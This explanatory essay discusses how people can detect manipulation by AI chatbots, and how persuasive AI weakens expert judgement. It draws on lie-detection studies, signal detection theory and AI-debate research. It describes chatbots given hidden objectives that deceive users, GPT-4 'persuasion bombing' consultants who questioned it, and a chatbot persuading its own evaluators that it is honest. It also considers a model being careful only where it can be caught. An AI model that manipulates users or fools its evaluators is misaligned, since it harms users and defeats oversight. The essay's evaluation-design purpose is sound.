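Ordinary users often miss manipulation, but hiring people who are unusually hard to persuade, such as police interrogators or champion debaters, to test a chatbot before release would probably help less than a developer might expect. Being hard to persuade is a different skill from telling manipulation apart from honest advice, and the professions that seem to teach people to tell them apart may mostly teach suspicion.

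### Resistance and discrimination

Resistance is the ability to keep one's opinion when somebody tries to change it. Discrimination is the ability to flag manipulative messages while passing honest ones, so a person who has it can still accept good advice. Explanation is the ability to name the tactic being used, which developers need to work out what to fix. People can have any of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who never listens to anybody may resist every manipulator without recognising manipulation, and a psychologist who can name every sales tactic may still fall for one.

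In the quiz where Claude argued for either the right or the wrong answer, people working alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right, while those who talked to Claude averaged 68.8 per cent across its truthful and deceptive arguments. Someone who ignored Claude completely would therefore have done slightly better than the average listener, but worse than someone who listened only when Claude was right, who would have averaged 76.3 per cent.

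Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, measures discrimination separately from suspicion. Suppose that every transcript gives an evaluator some impression of how manipulative it is, and that she flags it if this impression exceeds her threshold. Her impressions of honest transcripts follow a bell curve, and her impressions of manipulative ones follow another curve of the same width, further along the scale. Her discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

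d′ = z(share of manipulative transcripts flagged) − z(share of honest transcripts flagged).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. An evaluator's response bias, c, is minus the average of the same two z values. A negative c means she flags things readily.

Now take two evaluators, and suppose that 200 out of every 10,000 conversations, or 2 per cent, are manipulative.

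| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative transcripts flagged | 80% | 60% |
| Honest transcripts flagged | 60% | 10% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.59 | 1.53 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.55 | 0.51 |
| Correct flags in 10,000 conversations | 160 | 120 |
| False flags in 10,000 conversations | 5,880 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3% | 11% |

A catches more manipulative transcripts than B mainly because A is more suspicious. A company that tested both evaluators only on manipulative transcripts would hire A. But if B lowered her threshold until she also flagged 60 per cent of honest transcripts, she would catch 96 per cent of the manipulative ones.

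Even B's flags are usually wrong, because honest conversations are much more common than manipulative ones. If she raised her threshold until she flagged only 1 per cent of honest conversations, about 30 per cent of her flags would be correct, but she would catch only about 21 per cent of the manipulative conversations. Flags from either evaluator are therefore more useful for choosing what to investigate than for deciding that a chatbot is manipulative.

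### What lie detection suggests

Psychologists have tested for decades whether professionals can detect lies. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* reports that Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results for 24,483 people, who correctly classified 54 per cent of statements. These people recognised 47 per cent of lies but also mistook 39 per cent of true statements for lies. That gives a d′, a measure of how well they distinguished lies from truths, of only about 0.2, where 0 is chance.

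*The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that people with relevant experience, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, were hardly better than novices at detecting deception, with 54.5 per cent accuracy against 53.3. It also mentions studies in which certain groups, including secret service agents, did well. Critics have called those results a statistical fluke. If 1,000 people judged ten statements each by tossing a coin, about 11 of them would get at least nine right, but they would probably do worse if tested again.

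Experience can also make people more suspicious without making them more accurate. *He's Guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002) tested 44 police investigators and 40 students, half of whom had received training in interrogation techniques. Each person watched videos of eight suspects denying a crime, four of them guilty. The investigators were no better than the students at telling who was guilty, but they were more confident. Meissner and Kassin found that training and experience affected only response bias, by making people readier to see deceit. In the table's terms, experience had made the investigators more like A.

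Experts do much better when they can question the suspect themselves. *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which students took a quiz for cash prizes and had a chance to cheat while the researcher was out of the room. One expert interrogator then interviewed 33 of them and identified every cheat. In a second experiment, five other experts conducted 89 interviews and were right about whether the student had cheated in 97.8 per cent of them. Students who only watched recordings of the interviews were right 79.1 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 93.6 per cent in the second.

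Much of this success came from confessions. In the second experiment, the experts obtained confessions in 34 of the 40 cases of cheating, with no false confessions (Jarrett, 2014, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*). Anyone who waited for a confession and otherwise assumed innocence would have been right in 83 of the 89 interviews, or 93 per cent, about the same as the students who watched the recordings. The experts were right in 87, so they had some skill at reading people who didn't confess, but their main skill was getting people to admit what they had done.

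This skill probably would not work on a chatbot. The first interrogator threatened the students with an investigation and suggested that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad. An investigation is no threat to Maya's chatbot, and if the bank has told it to conceal its instructions, it may deny having any. But an evaluator, unlike an interrogator, can restart the conversation and ask again as a different customer. If the chatbot recommends the risky fund to Maya, to a cautious pensioner and to a student who needs the money next month, it is probably not basing the recommendation on their circumstances.

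*Active Deception Detection* concludes that people who merely interact with a suspected liar detect lies about as well as people who only watch. It recommends instead gathering information to check the story, asking questions strategically to bring out signs of deceit, and encouraging honest admissions. Structured methods like these can raise accuracy to around 70 per cent, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). If lies and truths were misjudged at the same rate, that would be a d′ of about 1.05.

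Some of these methods depend on how people lie. Judging a story by its detail can work because human liars often struggle to invent convincing details, but a chatbot can produce 37 checkable claims in 14 minutes whether or not they are true. Other methods make the interview mentally demanding so that a liar has trouble keeping the story straight, but these may work less well on software that can reread the whole conversation before every reply.

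Debaters, negotiators and magicians are more speculative candidates. A good negotiator habitually asks what the other side has left out, which would help against selectively presented facts. Magicians are practised at directing people's attention and might quickly recognise why someone has set a midnight deadline. Debaters know how to make a weak case look strong, but even after coaching they were less persuasive than AI. Being good at persuasion also doesn't necessarily make someone good at detecting it. All three groups are worth including in a test, but we don't yet know how well they would do.

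### Can people learn to discriminate?

Evaluators could also be trained by inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened version of a misleading argument or technique and shows them how to answer it. Smith and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculation and advance warnings increased resistance to persuasion by about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. If resistance follows a bell curve, the average person with this protection would be harder to persuade than about 65 per cent of people without it. But people could score well on this measure of resistance by rejecting everything.

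Researchers disagree about whether inoculation also improves discrimination. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed earlier experiments with games that teach players the tricks of misinformation. It found that players became more likely to call news false, even when it was true, but no better at telling true news from false. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

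The choice of news items may explain part of the conflict. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* points out that greater suspicion can look like better discrimination if the false items seem believable at first and the true ones already seem doubtful. Players then lose more belief in the false items because they believed those items more to begin with. The proportion of true and false items also matters, as there is some evidence that a game increased trust in true items when half the items were true, but not when most were false.

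Feedback may help too. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that players were better at telling misinformation from reliable information when the games included exercises with feedback. This is plausible because people who never learn which of their suspicions were wrong can't correct their threshold for suspicion. Police investigators and chatbot users may rarely find out. An AI developer could provide this feedback by giving some chatbots a hidden objective and revealing it after the evaluator has decided.

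These experiments used short news items, however, and an evaluator of chatbots has to judge whole conversations in which every sentence may be true.

### Trained people judging AI

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people chosen for their resistance to persuasion are better at detecting AI manipulation, at least in recent preprints. The closest evidence comes from researchers and specialists who label transcripts.

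While developing their warning tool, Smith and colleagues tried to identify manipulation from the text alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the chatbot's replies. Their agreement ranged from 0.352 to 0.486 on kappa, a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task barely agreed with them, with a kappa of 0.010 to 0.106. Smith and colleagues abandoned this approach and used the chatbot's private plans instead, since it had to choose a tactic before writing each reply.

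Kappa measures agreement, but it gives a rough idea of how accurate the labels could have been. Suppose the task had been only to flag or pass each reply, half the replies were manipulative, and both people were right with the same probability p and made mistakes independently. Kappa would then equal (2p − 1)², so values of 0.352 and 0.486 would mean each person was right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. If they tended to make the same mistakes, which seems likely for two people on the same project, their accuracy would be lower.

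Specialists didn't agree much more on difficult cases. For the Google DeepMind experiments, professors who study manipulation, deception and persuasion labelled a small number of replies that an earlier version of the AI judge had flagged. Akbulut and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.15 between the professors and the AI judge, and −0.046 between the professors and laypeople. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge applies a more stable concept of manipulation than laypeople do. That may be true, but 0.15 is too close to chance to support much of a conclusion, and disagreement with laypeople doesn't show that the professors were right.

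But people can sometimes detect manipulation even when their agreement is low. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), annotators compared ordinary replies with replies that a model had been provoked into making more manipulative. They picked the provoked reply as more manipulative 72 per cent of the time. Pairs of annotators agreed 59 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per cent expected if each had independently had a 72 per cent chance of picking it (0.72² + 0.28²). Under the same assumption, a majority vote of three annotators would be right about 81 per cent of the time. That is a reason to use panels of evaluators, although comparing two replies is easier than judging one conversation on its own.

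In the most encouraging result, from Shen and colleagues, two trained annotators rated 17 full conversations, some with a chatbot that had a hidden goal and some with one that didn't. Their ratings separated the two kinds almost perfectly. The average rating for how strongly the chatbot seemed to pursue a hidden incentive was 4.54 when it had one and 1.42 when it didn't. The sample was very small, and the chatbot's behaviour may have been unusually obvious because the software offered it manipulative tactics at every turn. The project's annotators also often disagreed about which tactic a reply used, so it may be considerably easier to tell that a chatbot has a hidden goal than to identify the tactics it uses.

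Annotators also differ in how much manipulation they see overall. When people scored conversations from CogManip, some gave totals ranging from 0 to 120 out of 150, while others used the scale differently. Yue and colleagues therefore rescaled each person's scores to the same average and spread before comparing them with the AI judge's. Rescaling is reasonable for ranking conversations, but it removes the differences in threshold that would determine which conversations each person flagged.

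### When evaluators push back

Evaluators who talk to a chatbot can question it, as Levine's experts did with the students, but their questions may prompt more persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT‑4's answers. The consultants had to analyse an imaginary company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the replies.

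When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT‑4 supported it with more statistics and other information. When they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and transparency, but kept its conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of logical argument, friendliness and claims to credibility. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

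Nobody had given GPT‑4 a hidden objective, so the study didn't test whether consultants can detect one. Stephen Downes, who writes about education technology, also objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have a correct answer. If it doesn't, defending the original recommendation wasn't necessarily a mistake. The number of participants is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives it as 244, and the smaller figure may cover only those who tried to check the answers.

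The study suggests why professional scepticism might fail. Levine's experts were trying to obtain an admission, but consultants who ask a chatbot to justify itself are prompting it to argue, which it does very well. Walsh relays the advice to check facts outside the chat. For Maya, that would mean looking up the fund's worst year instead of asking the bank's chatbot whether it is sure.

### Judges of AI debates

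AI safety researchers have proposed a different way to help a human judge: have two AI systems argue opposite sides and point out each other's errors. The judge wouldn't need to find every trick herself, but she would still have to recognise which side had the better case.

A later study suggests that experienced judges can agree about the parts of an argument and still disagree about who won. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, collected 38 debates between people and AI models and 13 between two models. Five professional annotators judged them without knowing that some debaters were AI. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.86 on questions such as the relevance of the reasons and the strength of the arguments, but only 0.41 on the winner.

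People were more critical of the AI's arguments when they knew or suspected that the source was an AI. They might have been better at telling good arguments from bad ones, or just more suspicious. The debates can't show which, because nobody could say when criticism was deserved on subjects with no right answer, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

De Wynter and Yuan also had four models judge the same debates, and the models' agreement with the human judges was often close to chance. On average, the models chose the second debater, an AI, as the winner in 62 per cent of debates, compared with 37 per cent for the human judges. The models almost never declared a draw, while the human judges did so in 24 per cent. All four models, which included GPT‑4o and DeepSeek R1, are old by current standards, so newer ones may be better judges.

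### A better test

To find out whether skilled evaluators detect more, researchers would need to know which conversations were manipulative. They can ensure this by planting a hidden objective, as Salvi and colleagues did with sponsored books. Participants were asked to name the books the chatbot had favoured, and the researchers calculated what share of the named books were sponsored. The average was 17.9 per cent when the chatbot pushed sponsored books without labelling them, and 35.1 per cent when it labelled them. But anyone who reported no bias scored zero, so these figures combine two abilities, noticing a bias and identifying what it favours. A test of evaluators should report them separately.

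A hidden objective isn't quite the same as manipulation, since a chatbot could pursue one with fairly presented facts. Researchers should therefore also record which tactics the chatbot planned and check that it used them.

The test would also need honest advisers, some of whom should recommend the same options just as confidently as the manipulative ones. Otherwise, evaluators could score well by flagging every firm recommendation. The warning experiment by Smith and colleagues had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether warnings improved people's ability to tell manipulation from honest advice or only made them more resistant. Evaluators should rate their suspicion from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no, so that researchers can compare them at every threshold. Evaluators should also qualify on one set of conversations and take the test on another, because some of those who did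 best the first time will have been lucky.

Each evaluator would have to judge many conversations to give a precise estimate of her detection rate. If she flagged 12 of 20 manipulative conversations, the estimate would be 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 39 to 81 per cent. Judging those and 20 honest conversations, at 14 minutes each, would take more than nine hours. Transcripts are quicker to read, but using only transcripts would remove the advantage Levine's experts had. Randomly assigning evaluators either to talk to the chatbot or to read transcripts of the same conversations would be better.

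Evaluators in both groups should rate what the chatbot recommends before and after talking to it. These ratings would measure resistance separately from detection, because an evaluator could flag the bank's chatbot as manipulative and still end up keener on the risky fund, or judge it honest without changing her mind. If the most resistant evaluators are no better at detecting manipulation, as measured by d′, developers should stop choosing evaluators for their resistance.

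### Persuading the evaluator

A chatbot that can persuade people about funds might also persuade live evaluators that it is honest. If an evaluator says that the midnight deadline looks manipulative, the chatbot could apologise, explain that regulations require the reminder, and praise her for checking. She might then pass the conversation because of the persuasive skill she was supposed to detect.

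Being more careful may not help evaluators detect more manipulation. *The indistinguishability of truth and perfect persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a manipulator could plant even the suspicion of manipulation, and could make people feel that they were thinking critically while it manipulated them. Every check an evaluator makes on her own reasoning then needs a further check. A chatbot could exploit this by lowering her suspicion of itself, or by raising her suspicion of an honest rival until her flags no longer indicated manipulation.

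The post describes a perfect persuader, and no existing system is close to that. Even the AI that beat champion debaters failed to convince about half of the people who initially opposed a stance. The regress also applies only to evidence the chatbot controls. Arguing about its motives doesn't change the instructions the bank gave it, the fund's record or what it told other customers yesterday.

Reading a transcript gives an evaluator some protection, because the chatbot can't adapt to her doubts, but written messages can still persuade her. As a compromise, she could write the questions and have software put them to several chatbots, some with a planted objective and some without. She would read the answers in random order, without knowing which chatbot gave them, and record her verdict before seeing any reply to it. This would lose some of the benefit of questioning, because she couldn't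 follow up an odd answer until the next round.

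## Can experts still trust being convinced?

A chatbot that can persuade evaluators can also persuade other experts, such as the financial adviser who was convinced, after an hour with the bank's chatbot, that the risky fund was right for Maya. Experts normally treat being convinced as evidence. This lets them accept strange new ideas when the arguments are good, and many advances have started that way.

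Some people who write about AI safety worry that experts who knew of a super-persuasive AI could no longer treat their own conviction as evidence. Such a system could convince people, including experts, far better than any human can, whether or not its claims were true. Experts might then start to behave like laypeople, who often refuse to let an argument change their minds. This is sensible of laypeople, since a good enough talker could convince them of almost anything, but if experts did the same, they would stop learning from each other.

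### What being convinced is worth

The damage depends on how often true claims convince the expert and how often false ones do. Suppose the adviser considers 100 claims about investments, of which 30 are true, so he gives each a probability of 0.3 before hearing any arguments. Ordinary arguments convince him of 80 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones, which is 24 true claims and 14 false ones. If an argument has convinced him, the probability that its claim is true is

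24 / (24 + 14) = 0.63.

Suppose that someone has used AI to optimise every argument for its effect on people like him. These arguments convince him of 85 per cent of the true claims and 75 per cent of the false ones, or on average 25.5 true claims and 52.5 false ones. The probability that a claim is true if it convinces him is now 25.5 / 78, or 0.33, barely above the 0.3 he started with. If half of the arguments are optimised and he can't tell which, it is 0.43.

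| Arguments he hears | Convince him if true | Convince him if false | Probability of truth once convinced | How often he is right if he believes whatever convinces him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 20% | 0.63 | 80% |
| Half ordinary, half optimised | 82.5% | 47.5% | 0.43 | 61.5% |
| Optimised | 85% | 75% | 0.33 | 43% |

Someone who rejected all 100 claims without listening would be right about 70 of them. The adviser does better than this when he listens to ordinary arguments, but worse when he listens to the mixture. His best policy is then to reject everything, which protects him from the false claims but also means rejecting all 30 true ones.

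With these figures, he reaches this point when optimised arguments make up about 27 per cent of the total. Beyond that, being convinced leaves the probability below 0.5. If he knew where each argument came from, he could ignore the optimised ones in the mixed case and listen to the rest. He would then be right 75 per cent of the time, recovering half of what he had lost.

The example assumes that optimised arguments are equally common for true and false claims. They may be more common for false ones, since a bank with an excellent fund needs them less. If they made up 30 per cent of the arguments for true claims and 70 per cent of the arguments for false ones, the probability in the mixed case would fall from 0.43 to 0.37.

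These rates are invented, but the quiz in which Claude argued for right and wrong answers allows a rough comparison with real people. Per 100 answers, Claude's truthful arguments corrected about 12 mistakes, and its deceptive arguments caused about 15. If participants heard both kinds equally often, someone whom Claude had talked out of an answer had about a 45 per cent chance of being right to switch. The paid humans corrected and caused about 8 mistakes each, which gives 50 per cent. Before hearing any arguments, people had about a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. Being talked out of an answer was therefore still evidence against it, but with Claude the evidence was too weak to justify switching. (This treats net changes as if they were individual switches, so it is only approximate.)

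The people in the quiz were not experts. Experts should be harder to mislead, but it is unclear how much harder. The consultants who questioned GPT‑4 and got more and more statistics in reply were professionals doing a fairly typical business task. Research at the MIT Media Lab on deceptive AI explanations found that people who were confident in their own knowledge were in some cases *more* influenced by misleading reasoning. Although confidence isn't the same as expertise, experts are usually confident in what they know.

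### Undercutting defeat

The adviser's discovery that the arguments are optimised is what philosophers call an undercutting defeater. It is a reason to stop treating something as evidence, but not a reason to think the claim false. Suppose a wall looks red, and then somebody points out a red lamp shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer good evidence that it is. A receipt for white paint, by contrast, would be evidence that the wall is *not* red. Like the lamp, the adviser's discovery only removes evidence, so it lowers his confidence from 0.63 almost back to 0.3, but not below it.

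Deller (2026), in *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, argues that highly persuasive AI will create undercutting defeaters for a very wide range of beliefs that people form through argument. He expects AI to become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, but doubts that it will be reliably truthful. In a commentary on the paper, McKenna (2026), in *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, explains that companies could build persuasive but unreliable AI even with good intentions. Developers can train AI to persuade because people can tell when an argument has persuaded them, but people often don't know enough to tell whether the conclusion is true.

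Deller argues that once a large share of all the arguments from which people form their beliefs are convincing but bad, being convincing no longer indicates that an argument is good. The mere possibility that an AI argument is wrong is not enough to undercut belief, because any argument might be wrong, and by that standard nobody would know anything.

Deller compares this to a test for diamonds. Diamonds conduct heat very well, so jewellers used to be able to identify them with a thermal test. In the 1990s, manufacturers began to mass-produce moissanite, a different stone that also passes the test. After that, passing no longer showed that a stone was a diamond, even when it was one. In the same way, he thinks, a belief that someone forms from an AI-generated argument could be true and still not be knowledge.

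Whether experts are already in this position depends on how common such arguments are. According to *Defeater Goes External*, merely suspecting a problem doesn't defeat a belief. The reasons for doubt have to be at least as strong as the reasons for the belief. The adviser would have strong enough reasons if he found out about the bank's instruction. A doctor who reads a good argument in a medical journal usually wouldn't, because she has no particular reason to think that anyone optimised it.

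This could change as AI writes more of what people read. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that AI had written all or part of about 9 per cent of news articles published in the United States. Most of that text was probably not optimised to persuade, so the figure can't be compared directly with the adviser's 27 per cent. Nobody seems to have measured how much of what people read is AI text optimised to persuade them.

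### Learned helplessness

Laypeople have long had a version of this problem. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, whose books radically rewrote ancient history. Velikovsky seemed obviously right until Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously right that he felt stupid for having believed Velikovsky. The replies to the rebuttals then convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all, and this went on for several more rounds.

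Alexander escaped by reading other cranks, whose theories were equally convincing but could not all be true. One traced Noah's Flood to a change in the Earth's orbit and another to the fall of Atlantis. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If someone now offers him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind. He points out that this is the correct response under Bayes' rule when false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones.

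Experts can also use his method to estimate how easily they can be fooled. Suppose a historian reads the cases for five incompatible theories and finds four of them convincing. At most one theory is true. If it is among those four, then three of the four false theories convinced her, or 75 per cent. Otherwise the share is higher. The adviser could run a similar test by asking a chatbot for the best possible case for the steady fund. If that also convinces him, his conviction about the risky fund was very weak evidence in its favour.

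Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and reserves learned helplessness for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He admits that this policy has a drawback, because only people who take arguments seriously can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. If most people ignore strange arguments, that protects society from charismatic cranks, and the few who do listen can pass on the good ones. It would be much worse if specialists stopped listening too, because nobody would be left to pass on the good arguments.

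People have some natural defences against bad arguments, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. According to McKenna, Deller thinks these won't solve the problem, because vigilant people will either still find AI arguments convincing, and so accept many bad ones, or become so suspicious that they reject good ones too. The adviser has the same choice between believing whatever convinces him and rejecting everything.

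According to Jones and Bergen, living with persuasive AI might make people suspicious of every new argument and lock them into their existing beliefs, or it might give valid arguments an advantage. The quiz slightly supports the more hopeful view, because Claude was proportionally better at correcting mistakes than at causing them. This advantage would do much more to spread true beliefs if most persuaders were arguing for them.

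### People who rely on experts

Maya has never seen the adviser's conversation with the chatbot. She knows only that a qualified person seems sure. If she trusts him as much as she would have a few years ago, she will move from 0.3 to 0.63 when she should move to 0.33. She also can't notice anything odd about the chatbot, because she hears its case from someone who sincerely believes it.

People can't avoid this kind of reliance by checking everything themselves. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that it can be rational to believe something without evidence of one's own, as long as one has good reason to think somebody else has it. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Marchal and colleagues apply the point to AI, which may increasingly stand between people and the experts they depend on. If the experts depend on AI as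 well, the chain gets longer, and a mistake near its start becomes harder for Maya to see.

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He discussed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Persuasive AI makes most of these less useful.

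A novice usually can't judge a technical argument directly, but can watch a debate and notice who has an answer to every objection. Goldman already warned that quick, smooth answers are a doubtful sign of expertise, because some people are well coached. Still, polished answers used to take effort, and people who knew the subject could often produce them more easily. AI makes polish almost useless as a sign of expertise, because any expert, good or bad, can now ask a chatbot to draft a polished rebuttal.

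Agreement among experts is informative only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose ordinary arguments have separately convinced two advisers, each with the 80 and 20 per cent rates. The probability that the claim is true rises to 0.87, but it stays at 0.63 if the second adviser merely repeats what the first told him. If optimised arguments have separately convinced five advisers, the probability reaches only 0.44, which is lower than when ordinary arguments have convinced one. A popular chatbot could make matters worse by giving all five the same misleading argument, so that their five opinions would be little more informative than one.

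Checking for conflicts of interest also works badly here. Maya can ask whether her adviser earns a commission on the risky fund, and he can truthfully say no. But the bank's interest still shapes his advice without his knowing it.

Credentials and track records are more reliable, and Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. But the adviser may have earned his good record in years when he formed his opinions without a chatbot. We can learn little from it about how he copes with optimised arguments, because it shows how well he judges ordinary ones.

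People don't always use track records even when they have them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants everyday dilemmas between selfishness and generosity. In one experiment, a chatbot first gave participants either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice, but this made no difference to how much its later advice influenced them. In another, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply on its own and accept it if it seems good enough.

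A persuasive chatbot would exploit roughly this habit, though we shouldn't make too much of the result. The dilemmas were minor, and moral questions rarely have agreed answers against which anyone could build a track record. People may be more careful about an adviser who has already lost them money.

### Could people just ask the AI?

An obvious reply is that the problem will solve itself. An AI system that could out-argue every expert would presumably know more than they do, so human experts would no longer matter much and people could ask the AI directly. This idea isn't far-fetched, since AI systems already know more than most specialists about many subjects.

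But the bank's chatbot may be able to work out which fund suits Maya and still argue for the one with higher fees, just as Claude argued for wrong answers in the quiz when instructed to. Persuasion may not even require much understanding. De Wynter and Yuan found that models could sway a debate's audience without showing that they understood how good the arguments were, though the models they tested are now old.

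The reply does make the useful point that people who consult a reliable expert don't need to find the argument convincing. Suppose an AI system correctly identifies 95 per cent of true claims and 95 per cent of false ones. If it judged a claim true, the adviser could raise his probability from 0.3 to 0.89 without reading the explanation. His own judgement of ordinary arguments could raise it to 0.63 at most.

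Someone would first have to establish the 95 per cent figure on questions like his, and make sure that the system has no reason to treat his question differently. Marchal and colleagues propose that a trustworthy AI system should be demonstrably competent, make falsifiable claims and be intellectually honest. Each of these needs evidence from outside the conversation. An AI system can't establish its own reliability by arguing for it, for the same reason that it can't settle the question about the fund by argument.

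It is also debatable whether an AI's verdict should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them. Adding it seems safer for now, because AI systems often give little sign when they are wrong, and the adviser may know something about Maya that the system does not.

### Discounting what advisers say

AI advisers might be no worse than the biased human advisers that people in power have always had to deal with. A defence minister hears from generals who exaggerate threats and officials with pet projects, and she learns to discount what they tell her. Governments sometimes get this badly wrong, but they usually survive.

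This is a fair point about AI that is only somewhat more capable than human advisers. It also shows that persuasive AI needn't give experts false beliefs. A minister who knew that optimised arguments would convince her of 75 per cent of false claims could put the probability that a convincing claim was true at 0.33 and would not be fooled. But she still wouldn't know whether the claim was true, because discounting corrects her confidence without restoring the information she used to get from being convinced.

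Discounting also works best when the direction of the bias is known. When a general who usually exaggerates threats plays one down, the minister has good reason to believe him. She cannot make this kind of inference about an AI assistant whose objective is hidden. The assistant may also draft her staff's memos, summarise the reports she has no time to read and choose which objections she sees, so that several apparently separate confirmations all come from one system.

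The assistant may also be right nearly all the time, which will encourage her to rely on it. If it gives her 199 sound recommendations and a dishonest one, its 99.5 per cent record is accurate, but it won't help her with the decision where the assistant had something to gain.

### Claims that people can check

Some fields are much better protected because people can test claims without anyone having to persuade them. Software can check a formal proof line by line, however elegantly it was introduced. A second laboratory can repeat an experiment, and anyone can compare a rain forecast with the day's weather.

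A check like this has its own error rates, which a persuader can't easily change. Suppose an optimised argument has convinced the adviser of a claim that has a 0.33 probability of being true. He then runs a test that 95 per cent of true claims pass and 5 per cent of false ones do. If the claim passes, the probability rises to 0.90. A good test can therefore restore most of the reliability lost to optimised persuasion.

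Testing doesn't fully make up for losing conviction as a guide, because experts still have to decide what to test. If the adviser tests only the claims that ordinary arguments have convinced him of, he runs 38 tests to find 24 true claims, or about 1.6 tests for each. With optimised arguments he runs 78 tests to find 25.5, or about 3.1 for each. Picking claims at random would take 3.3. So even in a field where every claim is testable, the number of tests needed for each discovery could roughly double. That is a serious problem when each test is a clinical trial, though it hardly matters when a test takes a minute on a computer.

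Checks also leave some things to judgement. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Experiments need interpretation, and forecasts about the next fifty years are little use to someone who has to decide now. Maya can look up the fund's returns, but she won't know how losing a quarter of her savings feels until it happens.

Medicine shows how a field can cope when single arguments are unreliable. Alexander describes a person who complained that doctors ignore exciting new studies and, almost immediately afterwards, that most medical studies are wrong. Because studies are often wrong, doctors wait for further studies and for organisations to review them all. This is slow, but it doesn't require each doctor to be hard to fool.

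Philosophy and ethics have very few checks of this kind. A philosopher can usually verify that a conclusion follows from its premises, but she can't run an experiment to find out whether the premises are true. This makes it hard to train an AI system to be good at philosophy. If a developer had professional philosophers rate a model's arguments, the training would reward whatever persuades philosophers, and nobody could measure how often the persuasive arguments were wrong.

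A developer could instead train the model on questions with provable answers, penalise it whenever it convinced a judge of something false, and hope that the habit carried over to ethics. That might work, but the model might equally learn to be careful only on questions where someone can catch it, and nobody can catch it on ethical ones.

A more ambitious hope is that philosophers could first work out a standard for good philosophical reasoning, something like the one mathematicians have for proofs, and then use it to check particular arguments. That might take decades, and there may be no such standard. People would also have to accept it. Many would probably judge it by whether it contradicted their own moral beliefs, and changing their minds would take persuasion, which the standard was supposed to replace.

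The loss in philosophy may be smaller than this suggests, since philosophers have never been able to rely much on being convinced. They have produced convincing arguments for incompatible conclusions for over two thousand years. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent refutation of the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation, nor met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly. But if people take moral advice from AI, as Landes and colleagues' participants did, philosophy will have a large and fairly trusting audience despite being the field with the weakest checks.

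### Too many arguments, or too few people behind them

McKenna agrees with Deller that AI may undercut beliefs that people form through argument, but disagrees about the cause. On McKenna's view, AI arguments could have this effect without being more persuasive than human ones, as long as they are about as good as high-quality human arguments and cheap enough that people with every kind of opinion can produce huge numbers of them. Many of these arguments will support incompatible conclusions, so many will be bad, and nobody will have time to examine more than a few. People's natural vigilance could then fail because there are too many arguments to check.

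The diamond example supports McKenna. The thermal test became unreliable because there was so much moissanite on the market, regardless of how easily each stone passed. Intellectuals also produce convincing arguments for incompatible conclusions, yet we don't dismiss everything they write. McKenna thinks this is because human arguments are slow and difficult to produce, so there have never been enough bad ones to make the rest worthless.

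The adviser's figures support this. Suppose AI-generated arguments convince him 80 per cent of the time whether or not they are true, no more often than ordinary arguments for true claims do. Once AI-generated arguments make up about 24 per cent of what he hears, a claim that convinces him is more likely to be false than true. If they convinced him every time, that threshold would fall only to 20 per cent. Once bad arguments are about as convincing as good ones, their number matters far more than making them even more persuasive.

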